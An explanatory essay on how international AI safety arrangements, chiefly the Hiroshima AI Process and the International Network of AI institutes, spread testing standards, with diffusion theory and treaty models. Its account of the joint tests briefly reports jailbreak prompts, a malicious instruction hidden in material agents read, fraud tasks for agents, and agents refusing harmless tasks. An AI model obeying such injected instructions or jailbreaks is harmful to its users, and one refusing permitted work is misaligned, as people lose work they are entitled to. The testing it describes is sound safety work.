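# How international arrangements with a core group and wider members spread AI safety standards

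## Core groups, wider members and the ways a standard spreads

International arrangements on AI safety are the codes, treaties and networks through which governments try to agree on how developers should build and test AI, and on who should check. Many date from 2023 or later. A few governments usually draft them, such as the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, or the handful of countries that run public institutes for testing AI. A larger group of governments then declares support, joins on lighter terms or sends observers. The commitments of these wider members vary a great deal and are often very limited.

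Cambodia and Kenya are both wider members of the Hiroshima AI Process, a 2023 G7 initiative that produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. They belong to its Friends Group, which Kenya joined on 14 May 2024 and Cambodia on 6 September, according to the Hiroshima AI Process' *News & Updates*. Membership carries few obligations, and the group's action plan describes it as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Most of the work listed in the plan is workshops, seminars and information sharing.

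Kenyan staff also took part in a joint test of AI agents, systems in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. Nine governments and public bodies ran the test through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks from scratch, including phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools an agent would need to attempt them. Kenya also translated test material, graded results by hand and helped to analyse transcripts from a separate set of hacking tests, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

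The Hiroshima code's first action, in the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on developers to use "independent external testing measures". A country whose staff can build and grade such a test can supply some of that outside checking, though the testers in the joint test were not applying the code, at least not by name. Cambodia and Kenya both joined the Friends Group. Kenya also worked on the joint test, which joining the group did not oblige it to do.

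### Members, standards and proof

Diplomats use a dozen words for these relationships, so this section defines three. The *core group* of an arrangement is the members that write its standards or decide on them. *Wider members* are states or organisations with fewer rights or duties: associates, observers, supporters, or states that only accept other people's certificates. *Accession* is the procedure by which a state joins, including any conditions it must first meet. A country can be near the centre of one arrangement and at the edge of another, as Kenya is.

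*Standard* is used broadly here to mean any agreed statement of what people should do or how they should measure it, including formal technical documents, codes of conduct and testing methods. Under a *two-speed standard*, some members are expected to do more than others, or to do it sooner. Much of the argument is about *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models and the systems that companies build on them. An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, whatever it is called. Britain's has "Security" in its title, and the European Union's is an office of the Commission.

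The remaining terms concern proof that a system meets a standard. Suppose a company in one country wants to sell an AI system to a hospital in another. The hospital wants *assurance*, which is evidence from testing, audit or certification that the system meets a standard. The company obtains it through *conformity assessment*, the formal procedure for showing that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. The hospital doesn't know the laboratory that carries out the tests, so it looks for *accreditation*, official confirmation that the laboratory is competent to do this work. If the two governments have signed an agreement on *mutual recognition*, each accepts the other's test results or certificates, and nobody repeats the work. The hospital then relies on a laboratory it did not choose and an accreditor it does not supervise, and laboratories can differ greatly between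 countries even when the standard is identical.

### From endorsement to practice

*Diffusion* is the spread of a standard from those who wrote it to others. It has four stages, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Endorsement: a government or company says publicly that it supports the standard.
- Written rule: the standard's content turns up in a law, a regulation, a procurement contract or a company's binding policy.
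- Working institution: some body has the staff, money and authority to apply the rule, and does so.
- Changed practice: developers build, test or release AI differently from how they would have done otherwise.

Endorsement is the easiest stage to count but the least informative, because a state can endorse a standard it already follows without changing its practice. When Australia joined the Friends Group in May 2024, *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, from its Department of Industry, Science and Resources, described the framework as consistent with the country's existing approach to AI and with principles it already supported. If that is true, it is a reason to expect that joining would not change Australia's practice.

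The welfare treaties of the International Labour Organization are an older example of the gap between signing a standard and carrying it out. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in their introduction to a journal symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, cite research on these treaties by Strang and Chang. Many countries ratified them, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries, because the poorer signatories lacked the means to follow through. Simmons and colleagues think the norm was strong enough that governments adopted it before they could carry it out, rather than that they signed in bad faith. Testing frontier AI takes scarce engineers and expensive computing, so we should expect the same gap with AI safety standards. If a government signs but has no institution to do the testing, that is only weak evidence that it was insincere.

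The stages need not come in order. A government can set up a testing team before its parliament passes any AI law. A company in a country that has not endorsed any standard can change how it tests because a large customer insists.

Changed practice is the hardest stage to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened anyway. The same difficulty arises for whole countries. Simmons and colleagues define diffusion as a process in which governments' earlier choices systematically affect the decisions of other governments. But governments can also make similar choices independently, perhaps because the same shock has hit them all. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, trace many national and international initiatives to one such shock, the release of ChatGPT in 2022. If thirty countries wrote AI rules in the next two years,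 some would have done so without reading any other country's rules.

### Four channels

Simmons and colleagues identify four ways one government's choice can affect another's: coercion (pressure), competition for markets, learning and emulation (imitation).

Under pressure, a weaker state adopts a policy it would not have chosen because a strong state, or an international body the strong state influences, has changed its incentives. Conditions on a loan from the International Monetary Fund are the standard example. In softer forms, large countries may act first and change the situation so much that others have little choice but to follow, as Mexico did when it liberalised its trade after the United States and Canada formed a free-trade area. The nearest case in AI is a soft one, the EU's hope that the attraction of its large market will spread its AI Act abroad. Its data protection law became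 a template in much the same way for countries that wanted to trade with it, a precedent Kerry and colleagues draw on. *Policy Diffusion*, a later review of the field, separates coercion from the other mechanisms because under coercion a powerful state or organisation enforces the adoption, while the others involve governments reacting to one another.

In this literature, competition means competition between economic equals, which is different from the pull of a big market. Governments watch the countries that compete with them for investors and export customers, and match policies that give those rivals an advantage. Simmons and colleagues expect policies to spread this way among small economies and among large ones, but not necessarily from the large to the small. Competition can loosen standards as well as tighten them. For example, Klein and Patrick (2024) report in *Envisioning a Global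 Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* that Chinese officials relaxed some AI rules, and their enforcement, for fear of stifling innovation and competitiveness.

Competition can also pull standards upward. In the same symposium, Elkins, Guzman and Simmons found that developing countries were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors once their closest competitors had signed. But the theory applies only if a policy visibly affects trade or investment within a few years and governments can tell who their competitors are. A safety standard meets those conditions only if buyers or investors care about it and can see who complies.

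Learning happens when other countries' experience changes what a government believes about causes and effects. The joint tests work partly this way. Seah and colleagues explain that the participants had found it useful to compare several models under test, so in the third round they used two AI models as graders instead of one to get the same kind of comparison. Learning does not always lead to the truth, however. Lee and Strang, also in the symposium, found that rich countries acted on evidence that shrinking the public sector helped growth and heavily discounted evidence that a larger one did. Learning is also difficult when an AI safety rule aims to prevent rare disasters, because a few years without a disaster give a government almost no evidence about whether the rule worked. Testing methods give quicker feedback, because two teams can run the same test and compare their results. Learning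 therefore seems a better way to spread methods than laws.

Governments can imitate a policy without evidence that it works. They adopt it because experts recommend it, because admired countries have it, or because it has come to seem what a modern state does. Kerry and colleagues observe that Brazil's AI bill resembles the EU's, but the resemblance could also come from learning or from an interest in the European market. The signatories that could not pay for the welfare treaties are examples of imitation. Imitation often produces endorsements and sometimes produces adequate written rules, but there is no particular reason to expect it to produce a laboratory.

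### Starting small or starting broad

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) observe that many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to have, and argue that this can be a rational strategy. A small group of committed states sets a demanding rule and admits others later, as they become willing to meet it.

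The reasoning is easiest to see with eleven states in a row, from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. They vote on a single limit that will bind every member. With majority voting the middle member gets its way. If all eleven join, the limit is whatever state six prefers. If only states one to five join, the limit is whatever state three prefers, which is much stricter. Breadth costs depth. (The original model uses a two-thirds majority, which does not alter the point.)

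Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replies that the result comes from the single limit, not from the number of members. He imagines three states around a body of water, two keen to clean it up and one reluctant. The reluctant state wants to keep its own pollution high but would be glad to see the others keep theirs low, so admitting it need not make the keen states pollute more. The keen states can sign up to low limits and the reluctant one to a high limit that is still below what it emits now, which leaves all three better off.

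He backs this with a bargaining model. Each state chooses a level $x_i$ of some harmful activity. It has a favourite level $z_i$ for itself and would like everybody else at zero, so its welfare is

$$U_i = -(x_i - z_i)^2 - \sum_{j \neq i} x_j^2.$$

One state, chosen at random, proposes a treaty that names the members and sets a level for each. If any invited state refuses, bargaining goes to another round. Once a treaty is in force, members punish a cheater by temporarily returning to their old levels. Under these rules, the treaty includes every relevant state, and adding a member never loosens the limit on any other member, except sometimes the proposer. In this model, letting members take on different duties eliminates the trade-off between wide membership and strict limits.

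In Gilligan's numerical example, four states would each like to emit 1 unit and a fifth would like to emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four cuts the total to about 3.47, and a treaty among all five cuts it to about 2.18. The fifth state cuts its own emissions only to 1.34, but this makes the treaty benefit the others more, so the proposer can ask more of them. Three of the four cut their emissions to 0.11 each, compared with 0.33 in the smaller treaty.

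How much of this carries over to AI depends on what the model assumes and leaves out. The fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, where it would benefit from the others' restraint without having to restrain itself. It signs only because, in the model, no treaty starts until every invited state agrees. Real core groups often go ahead without the holdouts, which gives states a reason to hold out. Members can counter this if they can keep some benefit to themselves, such as a lower tariff or an accepted certificate. Gilligan expects his result to hold in such cases too, but he did not model them.

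Gilligan also allows that some agreements, such as a shared currency, exist to set a single common policy. Agreements on testing methods arguably do too. In the hacking part of the joint test, the institutes first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts per task and the same cap on how much text a model could process, because they had learned from earlier rounds that small changes in method can greatly change the outcome. A country that used an easier version would be measuring something else, and nobody could sensibly recognise its results. So the old trade-off still applies to methods, even where Gilligan's argument removes it for duties such as how many models a country must test or how soon.

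The historical record is mixed. Gilligan cites the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, as an arrangement whose founders invited a wide range of states, including protectionist ones, without worrying about dilution. A later statistical study, *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, found that the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, had their strongest effect on trade when they had the fewest members, and that the effect faded as more joined until it was no longer statistically significant. This counts against Gilligan's view, though perhaps less than it first appears. The average effect would fall if early members relaxed, but also if they carried on as before and the newcomers changed little, which is consistent with Gilligan's model.

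A state that a demanding club turns away may look to another institution or build a rival instead of waiting to be admitted. Klein and Patrick warn that governments unhappy with one institution can do this when several overlap.

### An invented example with ten states

Suppose ten states are negotiating a rule on testing AI models before release. Its strictness runs from 0, meaning no rule, to 10. Three states will accept a strictness of at most 8, three at most 5, and four at most 2. No state signs anything above its maximum, every member complies, and a state outside the agreement counts as 0. All of these numbers are made up. Adding up the strictness across the ten states gives these totals:

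| Arrangement | States covered | Total strictness |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for everybody, at 2 | 10 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Club of three, at 8 | 3 | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| Club of six, at 5 | 6 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Tiers at 8, 5 and 2 | 10 | 24 + 15 + 8 = 47 |
| Tiers, but the middle three choose the lowest | 10 | 24 + 6 + 8 = 38 |

If there can be only one rule, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are right that the broadest agreement is the worst, because both clubs achieve a higher total. Their advice to start small and grow is also stronger than the club of three's total of 24 suggests. If the middle three states come to accept a strictness of 8 while they wait, the club grows to six members at 8 and the total is 48, slightly more than the tiers achieve with all ten. If they never accept it, the total stays at 24. The case for waiting therefore depends on the empirical claim that being left outside makes states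 more willing to accept a strict rule, through some channel. Pressure might have this effect, as might competition with members that sell certified products. Imitation could just as easily lead the middle three to announce their support for the club's principles without adopting its rule.

Tiers have a different weakness. The middle three states can sign at 5 or at 2, and if both tiers bring the same title, invitations and market access, 2 is easier to meet. Choosing 2 lowers the total by nine points to 38, which is still well above the total for the club of six. Two of the three strictest states would also have to drop to 2 before the total fell below 30. A designer can make the lower tier less attractive by attaching better benefits to the higher ones, as in proposals for tiered membership among the AI institutes, but then someone has to check which tier each member has earned.

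### When one state sets the risk

Adding up the number of careful states is reasonable for harms that accumulate country by country, such as fraud by AI agents. If Kenyan testers help to make models safer in Kiswahili, fewer Kenyans lose money to fraud, whatever other governments do. Each careful state removes some harm, so 47 careful states are better than 20.

Total strictness is a bad guide where one failure can reach everybody. Klein and Patrick note that governments cannot easily contain access to many AI models within their borders. If the danger is a model that helps someone make a weapon, or that its developer cannot control, safety depends on the least careful place such a model could come from. The same arrangements compare quite differently when scored by their lowest strictness. One rule for everybody scores 2, and so do the tiers, with or without the slippage, so the 27 points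 between totals of 20 and 47 make no difference on this measure. The clubs score 0, because the states outside them have no rule. Raising the three strictest states from 8 to 10 would add six points to any total that includes them but leave the minimum unchanged. Gilligan's formula falls between the two measures. It squares each state's harmful activity before adding the results, so the worst offender weighs more than its share.

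Even the minimum over ten states is too crude a measure for frontier AI, because most states have no frontier developer. According to Kerry and colleagues, only a small number of countries and large companies had the money and data to build the most advanced models at the end of 2024. If the invented example had a single frontier developer, based in one of the three strictest states, the club of three would hold it to a strictness of 8, the club of six to 5 and the universal rule to 2. The smallest club would do best, and the other seven states would hardly matter. If the developer were instead in one of the four reluctant states, neither club would cover it, but the tiers would, at a strictness of 2. If there were one developer inside the core and an equally capable one outside, the overall risk would depend mostly on the one outside, even if the core's rule were excellent.

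A tiered agreement can give the easiest terms to the state that causes the most harm. In Gilligan's five-state example, the heaviest polluter cuts its pollution by a third, while three of the others cut theirs by almost nine-tenths. It has the most to lose from signing, so it can hold out for easier terms. A state that hosts a frontier developer and is reluctant to regulate it would be in the same position. A two-speed standard could therefore place the weakest requirements on the country where the risk is greatest, and admitting fifty more supporters would not make up for that. Kerry and colleagues favour building coalitions outward from a core in concentric circles, but they accept that there is sometimes no choice about who belongs in the core. They see no possible wider consensus on the military use of AI until the United States and China agree with each other.

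## The International Network of AI institutes: ten members and shared testing methods

The network that ran the joint test with Kenya has a core group but, formally, no wider members. Ten governments belong, counting the European Union as one: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through its AI safety institute. The institutes compare ways of testing AI models and publish what they agree on, which no government or company has to follow. Members gain no market access and face no penalty for leaving, so pressure and competition can do little to spread the Network's methods. If the methods spread, it should mostly be because other testers find them useful or other governments want to look like serious testers.

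### From Seoul to San Diego and back

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a think-tank paper from just before the Network's first meeting, the statement defined no specific goals or mechanisms. It only listed things that cooperation "may include", such as coordinated research and jointly developed tests. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the same summit. In September she and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, confirmed its members, which included Kenya, though it had not signed the statement, but not Germany and Italy, which had signed and take part only through the EU.

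The Network had no accession procedure for Kenya to go through. Adan, Guest and Araujo noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that it had no written rules on who was eligible or how it made decisions. They saw it more as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body in its own right.

The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They met again in Vancouver in July 2025 and in San Diego in December 2025, where they confirmed a change of name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026 the members returned to Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, to mark the completion of their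 first guidance document.

Adan, Guest and Araujo noted that the announcement of the San Francisco meeting called the ten the "initial" members, which hinted that more might join. Two years later, no new members seem to have joined. The UK AI Security Institute listed the same ten after the Seoul meeting, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, still counted ten in November 2026.

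### Three joint tests

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. The third had two strands that worked separately, so each has its own column in the table.

| | Nov 2024 | Feb 2025 | July 2025, fraud and leaks | July 2025, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | One closed, one open | Two open |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language | 119 hacking challenges |
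| Languages | 14, in one benchmark | 10 | 9 | Not studied |
| Lead | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore | UK |
| Who ran models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with Australia and Japan repeating one language each | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | UK, EU, Australia |

(The February 2025 column covers the multilingual part of that exercise, which also had a cybersecurity part.)

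The November 2024 pilot best shows why shared methods matter. Its tasks were easy, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* says two of the benchmarks were probably already too easy to separate good models. Three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. All three showed it eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used identical examples. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. The teams swapped code and output logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how long they let it reason. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

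On a reading-comprehension test that includes unanswerable questions, the same model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the US team's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. This time the gap came from the instructions given to the model rather than from a bug. The American team had spent time tuning its instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other two gave basic instructions. All three scores are correct, but the American one is closer to what the model can do when somebody works at it, and the British one to what it does with little help. If a law had placed extra duties on any model that scored above 80, this model would have been covered only if regulators used the American result.

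The second exercise tested safeguards rather than ability. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Jailbreak protection was weakest, particularly outside English.

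The institutes also had a third model grade the same answers, to see whether automatic grading works across languages. It disagreed with the human annotators in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, they disagreed because a warning at the start of an answer led the grader to accept the harmful content that followed. Translation also caused problems. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, found that one prompt meant to test copyright violation involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

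In the third exercise the models acted as agents and did far worse. Seah and colleagues report average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. These rates don't measure safety alone, because an agent could fail by doing something harmful, by refusing a harmless request or by botching one. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed on execution. The Canadian team found that when an attacker hid a malicious instruction in material the agents had to read, the agents resisted it better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following any instructions in Farsi. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves, so a government that read only the headline score would be misled.

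The automatic graders also did worse on agents. The better grader disagreed with humans in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the second exercise, the grader had disagreed with humans in at most 5% of Kiswahili cases. The models and tasks differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that a grader good enough for chat answers in a language may not be good enough for agents in the same language.

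In the hacking strand, the three institutes that ran the tests varied the settings one at a time, and most changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), barely improved results. One model got worse as the randomness of its output rose, while the other barely changed. The more worrying finding was that some of the tests were faulty. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts at one of the two benchmarks, and in 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions named a file that did not exist, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. These faults made the models look worse at hacking than they were, which could falsely reassure governments.

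The institutes changed how they work because of the joint testing exercises. After annotators complained in the second exercise, for example, Singapore kept the automatic grader's verdicts off the sheet that human annotators filled in, so that the verdicts would not sway them. This is evidence of changed practice among the testers, but not yet among developers. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025.

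### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published eight areas of consensus and five open questions, mostly from its San Diego discussions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. The members agreed that evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before building or running it;
- report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test;
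- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its typical performance, and set the test up accordingly;
- check quality at the design and results stages, for instance by reading transcripts;
- describe each test separately in a report;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- give uncertainty estimates and make tests resemble real use;
- consider other languages and cultures.

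Several items on this list come from the joint tests. Following the third would have let readers see why the American reading score was nine points higher than the British one. Most working scientists would already agree with the list. It is useful mainly because ten governments can now cite the same text when a contractor leaves something out.

The open questions are harder. They include whether a test should rest on a "risk model" (an account of how the thing measured could lead to real harm), what evaluators should do first when time and money are short, which details are too dangerous to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it. Individual members have since addressed some of these. Singapore wrote about testing products. France wrote about limited resources, and recommends first working out what decision the test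 will inform, then starting with something that needs few resources. Canada wrote about disclosure and argued for openness with exceptions, such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons. This is a sensible way to divide work among ten institutes of unequal size, but each paper is one member's work, and the other nine have not necessarily adopted it.

*Best Practice* (2026), the document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed for Seoul, is the closest thing the Network has to a standard. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test other people's models, and covers automated tests graded by software or another model.

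The Network's document draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American member of the Network. It follows the draft on three principles of test design: making results comparable, matching real conditions of use and controlling costs. It briefly covers choosing benchmarks, writing code and adjusting settings, and refers readers to NIST for the rest. It goes into more depth on getting a model to perform as well as it can, which it calls capability elicitation and NIST calls performance optimisation.

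The members advise evaluators to split the test questions into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators use a handful, perhaps two to five, to explore how the model behaves. They use 70% to 80% to tune the instructions and settings, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% unseen for the score they report. With 100 questions, that could mean three, 72 and 25. If evaluators tune the instructions on the same questions they use for the score, the result will partly reflect their own familiarity with those questions as well as the model's ability. The members call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. They also want evaluators to check automatic graders against human judgement on a sample, and the two later joint tests strongly support this advice.

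The guidance recommends British software, Inspect, or Singaporean software, Moonshot, and for several practical matters it points to a starter kit from Singapore's media and technology regulator. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the February consensus as reflecting much of the American centre's own work, including the draft guide. The three countries that led the 2024 pilot therefore also supplied most of the material that the ten members endorsed. The American draft became the basis of a ten-member document within months, which is quick for international rule-making. Formal ISO/IEC standards for AI testing are developed more slowly.

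The guidance does not cover building new tests or interpreting results. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. The Network's second joint exercise tested safeguards and its third tested agents, so the guidance directly covers only the kind of testing the Network did in its 2024 pilot. The members say that many of its practices carry over to agents, which is true of the advice on graders and on reading transcripts.

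### The 2024 proposal for three tiers

Adan, Guest and Araujo wrote their proposal for the San Francisco meeting, when the Network's structure was still undecided. They wanted to admit more countries without slowing down the ones that could already do the work.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or equivalent | Votes, leadership of working groups, all shared resources | Take part in everything, lead groups, help run the Network |
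| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning | Working groups, some shared resources, no vote | Contribute to groups, share relevant information |
| Observer | Other countries, international bodies, universities, companies | Particular projects, selected resources | Give expert input |

Core members would also need good cybersecurity, because they would see everything the others shared. A small secretariat would have permanent seats for the most developed institutes, probably the American and British ones, and up to three rotating seats for other core members. Working groups would let a few interested members go further on a topic than all ten would together.

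The paper proposed a role for China between full membership and exclusion. The Chinese government could be an associate, which would allow cooperation on safety without giving it a vote or full access. If the United States found that unacceptable, particular Chinese institutions or scientists could be observers. Candidates included the Shanghai AI Lab and an institute at Tsinghua University. Britain had done something similar at its 2023 summit, when it invited Chinese officials to only some of the sessions.

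Companies would be observers at most. They know things governments don't, such as how to document a model, but members would keep them out of discussions of the Network's priorities, where they could steer it in their own favour. The proposal also suggests making observer status conditional on a company keeping the voluntary safety promises it has already made to governments, which is one of the few entry conditions it would place on wider members.

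The actual Network has adopted little of this. It has one tier of membership, and China has no status in it. Companies and civil society groups have attended its meetings without formal standing. Britain coordinates the Network, which has not announced votes, dues or rotating seats.

The single tier may not have been a mistake. In late 2024 CSIS took the inclusion of France, Kenya and Australia as a sign that more institutes were on the way, which implies that those three did not yet have fully established ones. On a strict reading of the proposal, they would have started as associates. They joined as full members instead, and each now takes part through a national institute. Diffusion therefore reached the third stage, a working institution, after they became members. Membership may not have caused this. In May 2024, before the Network had met, two French research bodies had already announced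 a joint programme to evaluate AI.

The proposal also has to address what a higher tier would be worth. A country that stays outside can read the guidance, download Inspect and Moonshot, and copy the test designs without paying or promising anything. This helps the methods spread, but it leaves a tier system with little to offer as a reward. The one thing many governments would really like is access to models before release, which the proposal advises the Network not to share among its members.

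A companion paper, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), compares three possible groups for writing safety standards. It rates the Seoul signatories high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, because so few countries have a say. It rates a globally inclusive group low on speed and expertise but high on legitimacy. The Network's membership is close to the Seoul group, with Kenya added. According to the paper, such a group is well placed to agree on safety thresholds for frontier models because its members have similar values and appetites for risk. So far, the Network's members have agreed only on testing methods, not on thresholds.

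### Who gets to run the models

In 2024 only a few institutes could test models before their release. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the American institute, told CSIS that it had commitments from all the leading frontier developers to work with it on testing. Adan, Guest and Araujo describe companies giving the American and British institutes early access to models, along with technical details. They give several reasons for not extending this access to other members. The information could help others build dangerous systems, and some members had weaker cybersecurity. Companies cooperated with the American and British governments at least partly because they were based in those countries and open to pressure there. The EU's AI Office also had legal powers that other members lacked, which might make companies more cautious about sharing information with a group that included it.

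A member's access to models therefore depends on its own deals and laws, and the Network provides no additional access. The joint tests did not change this, because the models in the first two exercises and in the hacking strand were open ones that anyone could download.

Most members don't run the models themselves, even when the models are open. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues coded what every institute did in each of the three exercises, which gave them 29 records. (Adan also co-wrote the tier proposal.) They distinguish design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computing, data, money and model access that a test needs. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the analysis tools.

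Kenya's role grew in designing the tests but not in running them. In the second exercise, its staff annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. For the third, they wrote fraud tasks, making Kenya one of only two non-lead institutes to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, and the scoring used Singapore's instruments. Of the four institutes that made substantial design contributions to the third exercise without leading it, Kenya is the only one with no record of running a model.

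Kenya has gained co-author credit for its staff on two international reports, and a test that other governments have used now covers risks that matter in Kenya. Its institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years. According to the public record, the institute has no computing resources of its own, so it probably could not repeat the test on next year's models without help. The study classes Kenya's part in the third exercise as "extractive collaboration", its least favourable category.

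That label seems a bit harsh on this evidence. There is no record of Canada running models in any exercise either, and it is a rich country with plenty of AI researchers, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps both institutes decided their time was better spent on languages. According to the study, the documents cannot settle whether the division of labour was chosen or imposed, and the link it finds between infrastructure and independence is partly built into its definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of being independent.

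The paper's practical point still holds. Kiswahili was among the languages the automatic graders handled worst, and the people best able to notice had no control over the graders. The paper recommends that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand. Trying this with open models would cost little and would show fairly quickly whether Kenya is limited by money, skill or simply how the lead institutes divide the work.

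### Agreements between pairs, and routes to outsiders

Pairs of institutes have been signing agreements since before the Network met. The United States and Britain signed one in April 2024, and Britain had further partnerships with Canada and France. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) summarises the latest agreement, a July 2026 memorandum between Canada and South Korea. Under it, the two institutes will exchange information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations, consult regularly, work on the problem of AI-generated content, and look for ways to test systems from development through to deployment.

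Under a bilateral agreement, two institutes that trust each other can discuss unfinished methods, or a weakness in a domestic company's model, without worrying about what the other eight members will do with the information. South Korea has run models in the joint tests and there is no record of Canada doing so, so Canada could learn something practical from its agreement with South Korea. But the agreement is only a memorandum, and the announcement mentions neither money nor access to unreleased models. Bilateral agreements are also a slow way to spread standards, because ten members make 45 possible pairs and a country outside the Network has to find its own willing partner.

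There is little evidence that even members have adopted the guidance in writing. About eleven days after the Seoul conference week, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a summary, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), on a government website. This is an endorsement by a government that helped write the guidance. A public contract requiring a supplier to follow it would be stronger evidence of uptake. The guidance also partly overlaps with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which already requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The guidance cites this earlier requirement, and the shared method could help people meet it.

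Singapore is the member best placed to reach countries outside the network. It is the only member that also belongs to ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which has voluntary guides on AI governance and its own regional AI safety network. Singapore also publishes mappings between its testing framework and others, including NIST's, so a company that has done the work for one framework can see how much of another it has already covered. Moonshot is open source, and the prompts from the second joint test, including those in Malay, are available with it. All of this makes Singapore's methods easier to adopt, but it doesn't show whether anyone in the region has adopted them. Evidence of that would be a Malaysian or Indonesian agency that runs these tests and acts on the results.

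The Network's testing can extend to countries outside its membership. The institutes tested models in Telugu and Hindi, for example, although no Indian body belongs to the Network. Indian users may benefit if developers fix the problems the tests found, but the tests have not increased India's own ability to test models.

### Dropping the word "safety"

The Network took its new name after the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes a continuing turn away from "safety" in NIST's AI work. The Network's mandate changed along with its name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

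The case against the change is that it narrowed the Network's mission. The governments that met in Seoul had promised to work on the science of AI safety. The 2026 guidance is about supporting "trusted adoption", and NIST lists the American aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. In 2024, Adan, Guest and Araujo thought the Network's most promising task was to agree on what a company's safety framework should contain. In such a framework, a developer sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. The eight areas of consensus do not cover these frameworks, and the kinds of test that the guidance leaves out are mostly those that check for danger directly.

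The reply is that shared measurement has to come first, because a limit on dangerous capabilities is of little use if three competent institutes can test the same model and get scores nine points apart. Governments can also work together on measurement when they disagree about regulation. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* says that countries with very different approaches to regulation increasingly agree that today's evaluations fall short. Adan, Guest and Araujo wanted the Network to avoid the question of how much risk is acceptable, because it depends more on values than on evidence.

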